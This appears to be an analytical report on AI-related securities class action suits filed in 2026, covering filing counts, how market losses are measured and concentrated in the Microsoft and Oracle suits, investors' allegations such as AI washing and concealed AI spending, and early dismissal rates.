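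These examples change the labels in only one period. Applying a stricter standard to every period would affect the trend much less. Secretariat removed 13% of Stanford's list, and removing the same proportion from each of Cornerstone's half-year totals would leave about 13 suits in the first half of 2026 and 10 in the first half of 2025. Labelling distorts the trend only if it becomes looser or stricter over time. It could become looser even if the definition stays the same, because as companies say more about AI, ordinary complaints about weak sales will quote those statements more often.

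AI suits more than doubled in 2024 under both trackers' definitions. Cornerstone's count rose from seven in 2023 to 15, and CRA's keyword count rose from nine to 23. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, however, Cornerstone's count rose by three, while CRA's count from ISS data fell by four. As a share of all suits, CRA's keyword count has barely changed, at 11% in 2024 and 10% in both 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

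AI suits make up at most 15% of filings in the first half of 2026 under all of these counts. The choice of definition affects the category's market losses far more than its number of suits. Classifying the Intel suit as AI-related would add only one suit but roughly $140 billion in losses.

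## How are the losses measured, and which suits account for them?

Two of the 15 AI suits, almost certainly those against Microsoft and Oracle, account for nearly all of the market value lost. The other 13 were fairly ordinary in size.

### Two ways to measure a fall

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Cornerstone Research measures how far that value fell for each company that investors sued, over two different stretches of time:

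- **Disclosure Dollar Loss (DDL)** = market value on the trading day before the class period ends, minus market value on the trading day after it ends.
- **Maximum Dollar Loss (MDL)** = the highest market value on any trading day in the class period, minus market value on the trading day after it ends.

DDL is meant to measure the market's reaction to the news that ended the class period. MDL ends on the same day but starts from the peak, so it is normally larger.

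Suppose Larkfield's 100 million shares had briefly reached $130 each during the year, returned to $100 by the end of the class period, and closed at $75 the next day. Its DDL would be $2.5 billion and its MDL $5.5 billion. The extra $3 billion comes from the fall from $130 to $100, which happened before the newspaper published anything about contract workers.

Cornerstone adds up the losses for all suits for which it has reliable data, converts them to 2026 dollars using consumer prices, and calls the totals the DDL Index and the MDL Index. Its published averages imply that it had such data for 102 of the 117 core filings.

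| 2026 H1 | DDL | MDL |
|---|---:|---:|
| All suits | $529 billion | $1,858 billion |
| AI-related suits | $385 billion | $1,349 billion |
| AI share | 73% | 73% |
| Change in the total since 2025 H2 | +77% | +86% |

The DDL total was the second highest for any half-year since 1997, after $544 billion in the first half of 2022. DDL from the AI suits alone exceeded the total for all suits in every earlier half-year but two. The MDL total was slightly below the $1,902 billion of a year earlier and well below the record of $2,472 billion in the first half of 2023.

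### A few very large suits

A few suits nearly always account for most of these totals. In the first half of 2026, the average DDL was $5.2 billion, but the median was $581 million. Cornerstone therefore reports separately on what it calls mega filings, which have a DDL of at least $5 billion or an MDL of at least $10 billion.

| Mega filings, 2026 H1 | Suits | AI suits among them | Total loss | AI share of that loss |
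|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By DDL | 9 | 3 | $450 billion | 83% |
| By MDL | 17 | 5 | $1,674 billion | 80% |

Mega filings accounted for 85% of all DDL, compared with an average of 68% from 1997 to 2025. That share was higher in only two half-years, the first halves of 2000 and 2022. Their share of MDL was 90%, compared with an average of 81%.

Losses were even more concentrated among the AI suits. Three of the 15 accounted for about $374 billion of DDL, and the other 12 for roughly $11 billion. Five suits accounted for about $1,340 billion of MDL, and the other ten for roughly $10 billion.

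Cornerstone also reports that two AI suits accounted for $1,235 billion of MDL, or 66% of the total for all suits. Without those two, AI's share of MDL falls from 73% to 18% ($114 billion of $623 billion). The other AI suits make up 11% of the remaining core filings, so their MDL is still somewhat larger than average.

### Are the two suits Microsoft and Oracle?

Cornerstone does not name the two suits, but its totals by circuit narrow down where they could have been filed. Total MDL was $1,026 billion in the Ninth Circuit, $485 billion in the Third, $218 billion in the Second, and at most $49 billion in any other circuit.

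One of the two suits is in the Ninth Circuit, and the other is almost certainly in the Third. No circuit's total MDL is large enough to include both suits, and the Second and Third together come to only $703 billion, so one must be in the Ninth. If the other were in the Second, the remaining 78 suits in the Second and Ninth would total about $9 billion, which is not believable when the median suit had an MDL of $2 billion.

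According to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), a Michigan pension fund sued Microsoft on 12 June in Seattle, which is in the Ninth Circuit, over slowing growth at its cloud business, Azure, and the cost of AI infrastructure. The D&O Diary (2026) reports that a shareholder sued Oracle on 5 February in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, over its spending on AI data centres.

Public share prices and share counts make it possible to estimate both companies' losses.

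| | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Class period | 1 May 2025 to 28 January 2026 | 12 June to 16 December 2025 |
| Highest close in the class period | $542.07 (28 October) | $328.33 (10 September) |
| Close on the trading day before the period ended | $480.58 (27 January) | $184.92 (15 December) |
| Close on the trading day after it ended | $433.50 (29 January) | $178.46 (17 December) |
| Estimated DDL, 2026 dollars | $350 billion | $19 billion |
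| Estimated MDL, 2026 dollars | $806 billion | $432 billion |

Microsoft's MDL is simpler to calculate. The shares fell by $108.57 from their October peak to 29 January. ConvexTrade's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2025* gives the peak, and Traders Union's *Microsoft climbs to $542 ahead of earnings* confirms that it was a closing price. The January prices come from Stock Alarm's *Historical Prices*. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to regulators, puts the number of shares at 7.43 billion a week before the January fall. Multiplying the drop in price by the number of shares gives an MDL of $806 billion.

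Oracle's market value, calculated from reported share counts and prices, fell by $420 billion, from $933 billion at its September peak to $513 billion on 17 December. The Asia Business Daily's *Oracle Soars to Biggest Gain in 33 Years* (2025) gives the September peak, and Stock Alarm's *Oracle Corporation* gives the December prices. The number of shares rose slightly between the peak and the end of the class period, from 2.84 billion in Oracle's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2025) for the quarter to August to 2.87 billion in its *Form 10-Q* for the next quarter.

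Oracle's class period ended in 2025, so Cornerstone would have converted its MDL to 2026 dollars. Cornerstone put DDL for the first half of 2025 at $403 billion in 2025 dollars and $414 billion in 2026 dollars, an increase of about 2.7%. The same adjustment raises Oracle's MDL to $432 billion.

The two estimates add up to $1,238 billion, within 0.3% of Cornerstone's $1,235 billion. The Asia Business Daily put Oracle's peak market value slightly lower, at $922 billion, probably because it used an older share count. That figure would lower the total to about $1,227 billion, so Cornerstone's number lies between the two totals.

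The estimates also fit within the circuit totals. Microsoft would account for $806 billion of the Ninth Circuit's $1,026 billion, and Oracle for $432 billion of the Third Circuit's $485 billion.

As another check, Microsoft's and Oracle's DDLs add up to about $369 billion, and the three largest AI suits by DDL total about $374 billion. The third would then have a DDL of about $5 billion, right at the threshold for a mega filing.

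Cornerstone has not confirmed the names, so this identification is still an inference. But any other pair of companies would also have to match the sum, the circuits and the DDL figures.

### How much depends on Microsoft

Reuters reported that Microsoft's fall on 29 January erased about $357 billion in market value. The DDL is slightly smaller because it starts from the close on 27 January, a day earlier. Microsoft's shares rose by $1.05 on 28 January and fell by $48.13 the next day, for a net loss of $47.08 a share, or about $350 billion.

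The Microsoft suit accounts for 66% of the disclosure dollar loss (DDL) for all suits and 91% of the DDL for AI suits. Without it, AI's share of DDL falls from 73% to about 20% ($35 billion of $179 billion). Subtracting Reuters' figure of $357 billion for Microsoft's loss would give 16%, but that figure covers a different time window from Cornerstone's.

If Oracle is also excluded, the remaining 13 AI suits account for about $16 billion of the remaining $160 billion in losses, or 10%. They make up 11% of the remaining core filings, so by this measure their losses are about typical for that number of suits.

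Removing the largest suits from only one side of the comparison, which can be unfair, makes little difference here because no other suit comes close to Microsoft's in size. The six mega DDL filings that were not about AI had a combined DDL of only about $77 billion.

A better argument for keeping Microsoft and Oracle in the total is that both suits concern AI, and the largest companies should count the most if the aim is to show how much market value is involved in AI litigation. The 73% figure is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to what a typical AI suit looks like or to any trend.

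The trend depends heavily on when the Michigan fund sued. It filed its complaint more than four months after Microsoft's share price fell. If the fund had waited another 19 days, until 1 July, the suit would have counted towards the second half of the year.

| 2026 H1 | As reported | If investors had sued Microsoft in July |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total DDL | $529 billion | $179 billion |
| Change in DDL since 2025 H2 | +77% | −40% |
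| AI share of DDL | 73% | 20% |
| Total MDL | $1,858 billion | $1,052 billion |
| Change in MDL since 2025 H2 | +86% | +5% |
| AI share of MDL | 73% | 52% |

There would have been 14 AI suits instead of 15. The press would have had to report a steep drop in DDL, even though the suits in court were almost the same.

### What the measures leave out

Cornerstone warns against reading these totals as liability or damages because both DDL and MDL reflect all the information that reached the market in the period, whether or not it related to the suit. Even so, Cornerstone's press release refers to the size of "alleged investor losses", and InvestmentNews used the same phrase for the 73%.

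#### Market moves and other news

The wider market accounts for very little of Microsoft's DDL. According to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 1/29/2026* (2026), the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 0.1% that day, and the Nasdaq composite, which has more technology companies, fell by 0.7%. Microsoft's shares fell by 10%. If they had matched the Nasdaq, the company would have lost about $25 billion in market value.

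The effects of different pieces of company news are harder to separate. Glancy Law's *Microsoft Corporation* (2026), a law firm's notice to shareholders, lists slower Azure growth, higher capital spending and disappointing numbers of paying users for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, all of which Microsoft disclosed on 28 January. If a court decided that the company had misled investors about only one of these, damages would cover only the part of the fall caused by that piece of news, but DDL would still be $350 billion.

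MDL is a much looser measure. Microsoft's shares had already fallen from $542.07 to $481.63 before the January announcement, the only disclosure to which Glancy Law's summary attributes investors' losses. That earlier decline accounts for about $449 billion, or more than half, of Microsoft's $806 billion MDL.

Oracle's case is similar. Glancy Law's *Oracle Corporation* lists four days on which bad news pushed the shares down by a total of $60.36. That is only about 40% of the $149.87 the shares fell from their peak to the end of the window.

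#### The choice of class period

DDL can also leave out losses that investors blame on the company. Oracle's four falls totalled roughly $173 billion, but its DDL is $19 billion because the window includes only the last one. The window also includes a rise in the shares on 16 December, which offset part of the next day's fall.

The largest of the four came on 11 December, the day after Oracle reported weak quarterly results and raised its spending forecast. If the class period had ended on 10 December, Oracle's DDL would have been about $67 billion in 2026 dollars, more than three times the actual figure. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose the class period when they draft the complaint, for legal reasons unrelated to Cornerstone's index.

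#### Company size

A large DDL mostly reflects the size of the company sued. In the typical suit filed in the first half of 2026, the shares lost 23% at the end of the class period. Microsoft's shares lost about 10%, while those in the typical pump-and-dump suit lost 85%. Yet Microsoft's DDL was about 900 times the median for pump-and-dump suits, which was $386 million.

The measures also count every share, including those that nobody bought during the class period. Oracle's MDL, for example, includes the fall in the value of chairman Larry Ellison's stake, which had briefly made him the world's richest person on the day the shares peaked.

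Cornerstone's settlement studies use another measure, called plaintiff-style damages. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a proxy for potential investor losses and reports that it was the most important factor in determining settlement amounts in Section 10(b) cases. Median plaintiff-style damages were $660 million for the cases that settled in the first half of 2026. Cornerstone's half-year report on new filings doesn't give this figure for the AI suits, so their $385 billion of DDL can't be converted directly into probable damages.

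#### Later recoveries

Neither measure changes if the shares recover. On 30 July, the day after Cornerstone published its figures, Microsoft's shares rose by as much as 17% as investors welcomed its quarterly results, adding about $483 billion to its market value, according to Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft's stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008*. That was more than the company had lost on 29 January, although the shares had fallen further in between. The Motley Fool Australia's *Microsoft (NASDAQ* (2026) listed them at $495.63 on 12 September, above their price just before the January fall.

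Anyone who held Microsoft shares from 28 January to September had therefore made back the loss on paper. But the recovery probably came too late to reduce damages, because the legal cap on damages is based on the average price over the 90 days after the correction. Stock Alarm's figures show that Microsoft closed below $433.50 on every trading day from 30 January to 17 April, which covers most of that period.

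### Were AI losses as concentrated in 2025?

AI suits probably accounted for a smaller share of DDL in 2025 than in the first half of 2026. Cornerstone Research put total DDL for 2025 at $694 billion, a record for a full year. The sector that includes healthcare and consumer staples accounted for 41% of that total, including 25% from healthcare services companies. If none of that sector's suits were about AI, AI suits accounted for at most 59% of the total. The technology sector's share was about 28%.

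Maximum dollar loss (MDL) was more concentrated by sector and circuit. In the first half of 2025, suits against technology companies had an MDL of $1,101 billion, about ten times the sector's half-year average since 1997. Suits in the Ninth Circuit had an MDL of $1,167 billion, about five times the circuit's average. In the second half, suits in the sector Cornerstone calls consumer cyclical had an MDL of $514 billion. Only eight suits in the Fifth Circuit had a combined MDL of $506 billion, compared with the circuit's average of $40 billion.

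When losses in a sector and a circuit jump by similar amounts in the same half-year, the simplest explanation is one very large suit counted in both. The 2025 figures suggest one against a technology company in the West and another against a consumer company in or near Texas. The totals do not show whether either was among the 16 AI suits Cornerstone counted that year.

If both were AI suits, AI losses in 2025 were probably about as concentrated as in 2026. If neither was, AI suits could account for little of the year's MDL, because suits against healthcare and consumer staples companies made up another quarter of it.

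The technology losses in the first half of 2025 also seem to have built up more slowly. The sector's DDL was only 9% of its MDL, compared with 29% in the first half of 2026, when Microsoft lost $357 billion in a day. The 2025 technology suits would therefore look minor if ranked by DDL, but close to those of 2026 if ranked by MDL.

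## What do investors say the companies did wrong?

Most of these investors say a company promised AI would pay off while hiding a fact that made the promise doubtful, such as the cost of building AI or a shortage of computing capacity. Others say the AI did less than the company claimed, or that it was harming the company's older products. A few say the company exaggerated an AI partnership to lift its share price. Many complaints combine several of these accusations. Courts have not yet decided whether any of the accusations in the 2026 suits are true.

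### The cost and capacity of AI

#### Microsoft

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and Azure, its cloud business, rely on the same limited supply of processors. The investors allege that Copilot was doing badly, so Microsoft spent billions of dollars more on it and gave it processors that Azure customers would have paid for. They say Microsoft was meanwhile telling the market that its AI business was thriving. The disputed statements quoted by BFA Law, a firm that represents shareholders, include Microsoft's claims that adoption was "accelerating rapidly" and that Windows had "best in class AI capabilities".

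The D&O Diary's *Microsoft Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) lists what Microsoft allegedly concealed:

- Copilot had problems with branding, usability, computing capacity and working alongside other products.
- Microsoft's own flagship AI model ranked well below competitors' models on several benchmark tests.
- Microsoft needed to raise its capital spending by billions of dollars and divert processors from Azure to make Copilot competitive.
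- Few business customers were paying for Copilot, and it was losing market share.

On 28 January 2026, Microsoft reported that growth at Azure and its other cloud businesses had slowed from 40% to 39%, and forecast 37% to 38% for the next quarter. Capital spending for the quarter was $37.5 billion, up nearly 66% from a year earlier and $3.2 billion more than analysts had projected. Microsoft also disclosed that it had sold 15 million Copilot seats. Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026) compares this with more than 450 million commercial users of Microsoft 365, the office software Copilot works with, so only about 3% had a paid seat. The shares fell 10% the next day.

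The investors say that Azure's growth was below analysts' expectations, but CNA reported that the 39% growth matched forecasts. If CNA is right, the quarter's growth explains less of the fall in the share price, and the suit depends more on the claims about spending and Copilot.

The claim about processors looks like the strongest part of the case, because outsiders could not see how Microsoft was dividing them between Azure and Copilot. The claim about benchmark tests looks weaker, because developers and researchers usually publish the rankings, so Microsoft could hardly have hidden a poor result.

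City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) also names chief executive Satya Nadella, finance chief Amy Hood and two other executives as defendants. The Michigan fund no longer leads the case. On 8 September the court appointed as lead counsel Labaton Keller Sucharow, which represents a much larger investor, South Korea's National Pension Service. Microsoft did not immediately respond to requests for comment when news of the suit broke in June, CNA reported.

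#### Oracle

Oracle builds data centres for AI, including some used by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its investors say Oracle told them that its spending would quickly produce revenue and profit. They accuse it of concealing that spending would rise much faster than near-term revenue, creating risks for its debt, credit rating and cash flow.

Some of those risks were being discussed publicly by late September 2025, when at least one analyst advised clients to sell the shares, saying Oracle was overestimating its deal with OpenAI. On 10 December, Oracle reported slower revenue growth than analysts expected and capital spending that exceeded its cash from operations by more than $10 billion. It also raised its capital spending forecast for the fiscal year to $50 billion, from $35 billion in September. A news report then revealed that one of its sources of debt financing had backed out.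 By 17 December the shares had fallen 46% from their September peak.

The D&O Diary said the suit "reads more like a mismanagement case than a misrepresentation case" and called it premature because nobody yet knew whether the investment would succeed. The objection is serious because a company can spend recklessly without committing securities fraud if it is honest about what it is doing.

The investors may be able to avoid this problem by relying on the September forecast. If Oracle's executives knew at the time that $35 billion was far too low, the forecast was a misrepresentation and not just a bad plan. But the 1995 Act protects forecasts, so the investors would have to prove that the executives actually knew it was false, and could still lose if Oracle attached meaningful warnings.

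Two European fund managers, Sparinvest and SEB Funds, now lead the case. They filed an amended complaint on 14 July 2026, according to *Oracle Corporation*, a notice by their lawyers, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check.

#### CoreWeave and Fermi

CoreWeave can count revenue from a contract only after it installs the equipment the customer will use, so construction delays also delay its revenue. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026), the company raised $1.5 billion in its initial public offering in March 2025. By June its share price had risen nearly 350%, while executives described demand as "robust" and "unprecedented".

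Raymond Masaitis, an investor, sued CoreWeave on 12 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026), he alleges that the company promised more capacity than it could deliver and understated the risk of relying on one data-centre supplier. He does not need to dispute that demand was strong to argue that CoreWeave could not meet it.

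The bad news arrived in stages:

- On 30 October 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific, a company that was helping to build CoreWeave's data centres, rejected a merger with CoreWeave, according to BFA Law's *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Class Action Lawsuit*.
- On 10 November, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year and blamed a developer that was behind schedule.
- On 15 December, the Wall Street Journal described delays at several sites and reported that the developer had begun flagging them nine months before the November announcement.

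Masaitis says that the shares fell after both the November and December disclosures. The nine-month gap could become his best evidence, since it puts the first warnings in about February 2025, before CoreWeave went public. A private warning to CoreWeave's executives would suggest that they knew their forecasts were too optimistic, but if the developer gave the warning publicly, investors could have known too. The case was still at an early stage in November 2026.

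Fermi, which plans to generate electricity for AI data centres, faced a similar suit a few days before CoreWeave. Its investors say it overstated demand and failed to disclose how heavily it relied on a single customer, according to CRA.

### AI washing

In an AI-washing suit, investors say that a company exaggerated what its AI could do or how much it used AI. Larkfield's boast that its AI handled most orders is a typical target. The clearest 2026 example is part of the Microsoft case, where investors say that the company advertised leading AI while its own model trailed its competitors' models.

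The D&O Diary uses the term more broadly, to include exaggerated business prospects. Its *Power Supply Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) applies it to a suit against Power Solutions International, which makes engines and power systems. The company told investors that sales to AI data centres were "high growth, higher-margin" business. On 2 March 2026 it reported that its gross margin had fallen 8% in a year, because of inefficiencies as it expanded production for those customers. The shares fell nearly 29%, and an investor sued on 20 March.

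Nobody in that case disputes what any AI system can do. Calling it AI washing would extend the term to almost any overoptimistic statement by a supplier to the AI industry. The suit is more like those against Oracle and CoreWeave.

Two earlier cases fit the narrow meaning better. In 2025, a pension fund sued Apple for promoting a more capable version of its Siri assistant to sell the iPhone 16. According to Shah and colleagues, the investors accuse Apple of marketing AI features without a working prototype or any reasonable basis for thinking it could deliver them. The missing prototype matters because the law protects predictions, and an announcement that a feature is coming is partly a prediction. But the investors can argue that the announcement also implied the feature was already well on its way. They filed an amended complaint in January 2026, and the case was still pending in November.

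Investors sued Oddity Tech, an e-commerce company, in 2024. Oddity had advertised "proprietary AI" that matched customers with products, but a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) reported that the system was little more than a questionnaire. This accusation is much easier to test than the one against Apple because the parties can examine how the software makes its recommendations.

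Other investors have said, as in Larkfield's case, that people did the work credited to AI. CRA describes a suit against Opendoor, which buys and sells houses, over an algorithm that supposedly set prices without human help. The investors say that employees made the decisions because the algorithm was "largely inaccurate". Investors suing Innodata, a data company, say that it supplied human labour to AI developers and did no AI work itself.

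In the most extreme case, investors in iLearningEngines said it had misled them about its AI credentials. The company lost 99% of its peak market value of $2.4 billion and filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. In April 2026, a month after a judge dismissed the investors' suit, federal prosecutors charged the company's chief executive and finance chief with defrauding investors and banks.

### Failures and side effects

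The investors suing ZoomInfo say that it kept quiet about the damage AI was doing to the parts of its business other than its AI products. They accept that those products exist and do not accuse the company of exaggerating them.

ZoomInfo sells data and software to sales teams, mostly through per-user subscriptions. From November 2025 to May 2026, it told investors that its new AI products would help it keep customers and increase revenue. According to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related Securities Litigation Continues to Evolve* (2026), the investors say that customers were meanwhile leaving those subscriptions to pay only for what they used or to build their own sales tools with AI. In May, ZoomInfo lowered its forecast for the year and discussed the move away from subscriptions. The shares fell about 33%, and investors sued on 25 June.

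Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover pure omissions, so the investors need to identify a statement that ZoomInfo's silence made misleading. The obvious candidates are its promises about keeping customers. If ZoomInfo already knew that AI was helping to drive customers away, it gave investors only the favourable facts.

A 2025 suit against Reddit has the same structure, except that the AI belonged to another company. Google had begun to answer search queries with AI-generated summaries, which allegedly led fewer people to click through to Reddit. The investors say Reddit assured them there was no serious long-term risk even though its traffic was already suffering.

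Side effects of this kind are a newer subject than AI that simply fails. Shah and colleagues describe two examples:

- **The Trade Desk (2025):** The company presented its new AI advertising platform as a smooth upgrade that was speeding up growth. Investors say that it was struggling to move customers to the platform and described such problems only as future risks. The shares fell sharply after it missed its revenue forecast.
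- **Upstart (2022):** The company used AI to decide who should get a loan and at what price. Investors say that the model could not cope with rising interest rates and mispriced loans, so Upstart had to fund some of them itself. CRA calculates that Upstart lost about 95% of its peak market value of $30.3 billion.

Upstart's investors also say its system needed more human help than the company admitted, so the case is about AI washing too. A company that exaggerates its AI will often have to hide the AI's failures as well. In CRA's review, 19 of the 25 suits over concealed limitations or failures also alleged AI washing.

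Investors accuse CVS, the pharmacy and health insurance company, of hiding its use of AI rather than exaggerating it. They say CVS used AI to deny elderly patients expensive care, and that its profits depended on this risky practice. CRA found no other suit over undisclosed AI use among the 87 it reviewed.

The Legal 500 groups ZoomInfo with Microsoft and Sprinklr, a customer-service software company, as firms accused of hiding the cost of a shift to AI. Sprinklr is a doubtful example. Cooley, which defended Sprinklr, describes the suit in *Sprinklr Wins New York Federal Court Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). The suit was about moving staff and resources to software for contact centres, and the share price fell in 2023 and 2024. Cooley calls the company "AI-native" but does not mention any dispute over AI.

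### AI announcements that lift a share price

At 8 a.m. on 27 January 2026, Richtech Robotics, a robot maker in Las Vegas, announced a "hands-on collaboration with Microsoft" to develop AI for its robots. Its shares closed that day at $5.51, up 44.6% from $3.81. The next morning it announced that it was selling 8.5 million new shares to an institutional investor for $38.7 million.

The next day, Koppelman quoted Microsoft in *Microsoft Denies Deal with Richtech Robotics* as saying that Richtech had taken part in a "standard customer engagement" with "no commercial element". The shares fell 20.87% to $4.02. Investors sued on 2 February, with a class period of just over two days.

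The Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) accuses Richtech of inventing a relationship with Microsoft to raise the price of the new shares. The motive is plausible because Richtech sold the shares for about $4.55 each, raising roughly $6.3 million more than it would have at the price before the announcement. That extra money was more than its revenue for its entire last fiscal year, which was $5 million.

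The dispute is over whether the word "collaboration" was misleading. Richtech did not call the arrangement commercial in the passages the investors quote, and Microsoft confirmed that the two companies had worked together in some form. The investors must therefore show that the press release as a whole gave a false impression. Its heading described a "joint engineering effort", which is a favourable description of a programme open to any interested customer.

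When Koppelman asked for comment, Richtech pointed to its annual report, which had disclosed a "non-commercial technology collaboration" with Microsoft a week before the announcement. Richtech did not explain why the press release omitted "non-commercial". The annual report helps Richtech because the truth was already public, but it also suggests that executives knew the arrangement was not commercial when they promoted it.

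Koppelman's publisher, Hunterbrook Media, has an affiliate that had bet that Richtech's shares would fall. That is a reason to be wary of the article's harsher conclusions about the company, but it does not affect Microsoft's statement.

Datavault AI, which runs data-management platforms, faces similar accusations. According to the law firm Scott+Scott's notice, *Datavault AI Inc*, investors accuse the company of overstating the value of its partnerships and the allegedly minimal amount of trading on its platform. Wolfpack Research, a short seller, wrote that Datavault's partners lacked the money to keep their commitments. The shares fell more than 19%, according to Robbins Geller's *Datavault AI Inc. Class Action Lawsuit*.

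Datavault responded by suing Wolfpack and its founder for defamation. In its *Complaint*, it accused them of a "short-and-distort" campaign, which means betting against a company and then spreading false reports about it.

#### Pump-and-dump suits

Richtech's case resembles a pump-and-dump scheme. Suits over such schemes increased sharply in 2026, but few of them are about AI.

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026) counted eight pump-and-dump suits in the first half of the year, up from two in late 2025. The D&O Diary counted six, plus three over other kinds of stock promotion and one over fake purchase orders. The Legal 500 reports that NERA counted 11, up from at most two a year from 2022 to 2025, and describes AI as "a common thread".

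Cornerstone's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that the connection between AI suits and pump-and-dump suits is weak. Three law firms brought all ten suits that Cornerstone classes as pump-and-dump, and none of them is among the four firms that brought 12 of the 15 AI suits. Only the other three AI suits could therefore belong to both categories. One of those three is probably the suit against Microsoft, because its complaint lists Keller Rohrback, a firm in neither group.

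Nine of the ten pump-and-dump suits were against companies based outside the United States, and in nearly all of them investors accused insiders of taking part in the scheme. Richtech, by contrast, is American, and its investors accuse it of raising money for the company, not of helping insiders sell their own shares. Its shares fell 21%, compared with 85% in the typical pump-and-dump suit.

### Which suits did Cornerstone count?

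Cornerstone gives the locations and some of the legal claims of the 15 AI suits it counted, but not their names. Court records and news reports make it possible to identify six with reasonable confidence.

| Company | Filed in 2026 | Federal court | Match with Cornerstone's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | Early January | New York | The only AI suit with a Section 11 claim |
| CoreWeave | 12 January | New Jersey | One of three in the Third Circuit |
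| Richtech Robotics | 2 February | Nevada | The only one in Nevada |
| Oracle | 5 February | Delaware | One of three in the Third Circuit |
| Microsoft | 12 June | Washington | One of two in Washington |
| ZoomInfo | 25 June | Washington | One of two in Washington |

Of the other nine suits, three are in California, two are in the Second Circuit, and the First, Third, Fifth and Sixth Circuits have one each. One of the California suits may be against Intuit, a software company based there. The Legal 500 lists the Intuit suit among the biggest pending AI cases.

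Datavault's investors sued in Pennsylvania, which is in the Third Circuit, so that suit could be the third one there. But Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Datavault AI Inc.* gives its case number as 5548. Courts number cases in the order they arrive, so such a high number suggests that the investors sued after June.

A county pension fund filed a second suit against Oracle in Tennessee. This is probably not the Sixth Circuit case that Cornerstone counted, because Oracle's losses would have made that circuit's total far higher than Cornerstone reported.

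The D&O Diary and Cornerstone had similar totals at midyear but did not count exactly the same cases. The clearest example is Power Solutions, which The D&O Diary counted as the sixth AI suit of the year. It was filed in Illinois, where Cornerstone counted no AI suits.

### Have the accusations moved from capability to spending?

AI washing was the most common accusation in Secretariat's review of 51 suits from 2020 to 2025, appearing in 33 of them (65%). Eighteen suits (35%) concerned undisclosed risks or limitations, and six (12%) concerned failures of an algorithm. Some suits fell into more than one group.

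CRA, which reviewed 87 suits from 2021 to March 2026, reached a different ranking:

| Accusation in CRA's review | Suits | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overstated demand for AI products, or the business they would bring in | 67 | 77% |
| AI washing | 37 | 43% |
| Concealed limitations or failures | 25 | 29% |
| Inadequate warnings about AI risks | 24 | 28% |
| Misleading statements about AI research or investment | 19 | 22% |
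| False claims of validation by tests | 7 | 8% |
| Concealed costs or financial harm | 6 | 7% |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 | 1% |

Much of the disagreement is over definitions. Secretariat treats a false claim that AI was increasing revenue as AI washing, while CRA puts it in the first row of the table. In 27 of the 37 suits that CRA classifies as AI washing, investors also accuse the company of exaggerating demand.

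Accusations of concealed costs were still rare in March 2026 by CRA's count, even with the Oracle suit included. The Microsoft suit came three months later, so the idea that investors now sue mainly over spending is based on a few very large and very recent cases.

The six identified suits seem to support that idea. Microsoft's and Oracle's investors complain about spending, CoreWeave's complain about capacity, and only Microsoft's make a clear claim about how good the AI was. But the other nine suits could easily reverse this pattern. If all nine allege AI-washing, the accusation appears in ten of the 15 suits, or 67%, almost exactly Secretariat's figure for earlier years.

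The evidence of a shift towards data centres is much stronger, since five of the six data-centre suits Cornerstone counted were filed in the first half of 2026. If the six were scattered at random among all 72 AI suits since 2020, the odds of at least five falling in the latest 15 would be about 1 in 900. Those odds overstate the evidence because the most striking category was chosen after seeing the figures, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

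Not every suit over a data centre is about spending. CoreWeave's investors complain about late construction, and Fermi's about its reliance on one customer. Investors also still sue over AI products, and seven of the 15 suits concerned AI development, more than any other group. But accusations about spending now involve more market value than the older ones, because the suits against Microsoft and Oracle account for over 90% of the AI suits' maximum dollar loss.

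Investors have filed at least one more spending-related suit since midyear. The D&O Diary's *Another AI Spending-Related Securities Class Action* (2026) describes a suit against Rackspace, a cloud company that announced an AI partnership with the chipmaker AMD in May 2026 and cut about 15% of its workforce in June as it moved towards AI. On 9 July, Rackspace lowered its revenue and profit forecasts, partly because of the near-term cost of that move, and its shares fell 33.6%. Rackspace is far smaller than Microsoft or Oracle, so investors are no longer bringing these suits only against the largest companies.

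## How have courts ruled, and what have the suits paid?

Most AI-related suits are still undecided. NERA's Ivelina Velikova and Svetlana Starykh, writing on Mondaq, counted 65 filed since 2022. Sixteen had ended in dismissal, four had settled, and most of the others were pending. Investors who lost had usually challenged statements that were vague or that they could not show to be false. Those who got past a motion to dismiss had usually found a specific statement that could be checked against the company's records.

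### Why the dismissal rate misleads

Of the 20 AI suits that had ended, 16 (80%) ended in dismissal. Among all federal suits that ended in the first half of 2026, excluding merger suits and other less common types, the dismissal rate was 58% (56 of 96). Timing alone could explain the whole gap, so it may not mean that AI suits are weaker than others.

According to NERA figures summarised by Cooley, the median dismissal comes 1.5 years after the first complaint, while the median settlement takes 3.7 years. Because AI-related suits are recent, few of the strong ones have had time to settle, although many of the weak ones have had time to fail.

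A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. NERA counted 17 AI suits in 2025 and 18 in the first half of 2026, which leaves 30 for 2022 to 2024. Suppose investors filed those 30 at a steady ten a year. Suppose also that half of all AI suits end in dismissal after exactly 1.5 years, and the other half settle after exactly 3.7 years. By the end of June 2026:

- all 30 suits from 2022 to 2024 would be old enough for a dismissal, so 15 would have ended that way;
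- only the eight suits filed before mid-October 2022 would be old enough for a settlement, so four would have settled.

The dismissal rate among finished suits would then be 79% (15 of 19), although the true rate in the model is 50%. The actual counts are almost the same, with 16 suits dismissed and four finished another way.

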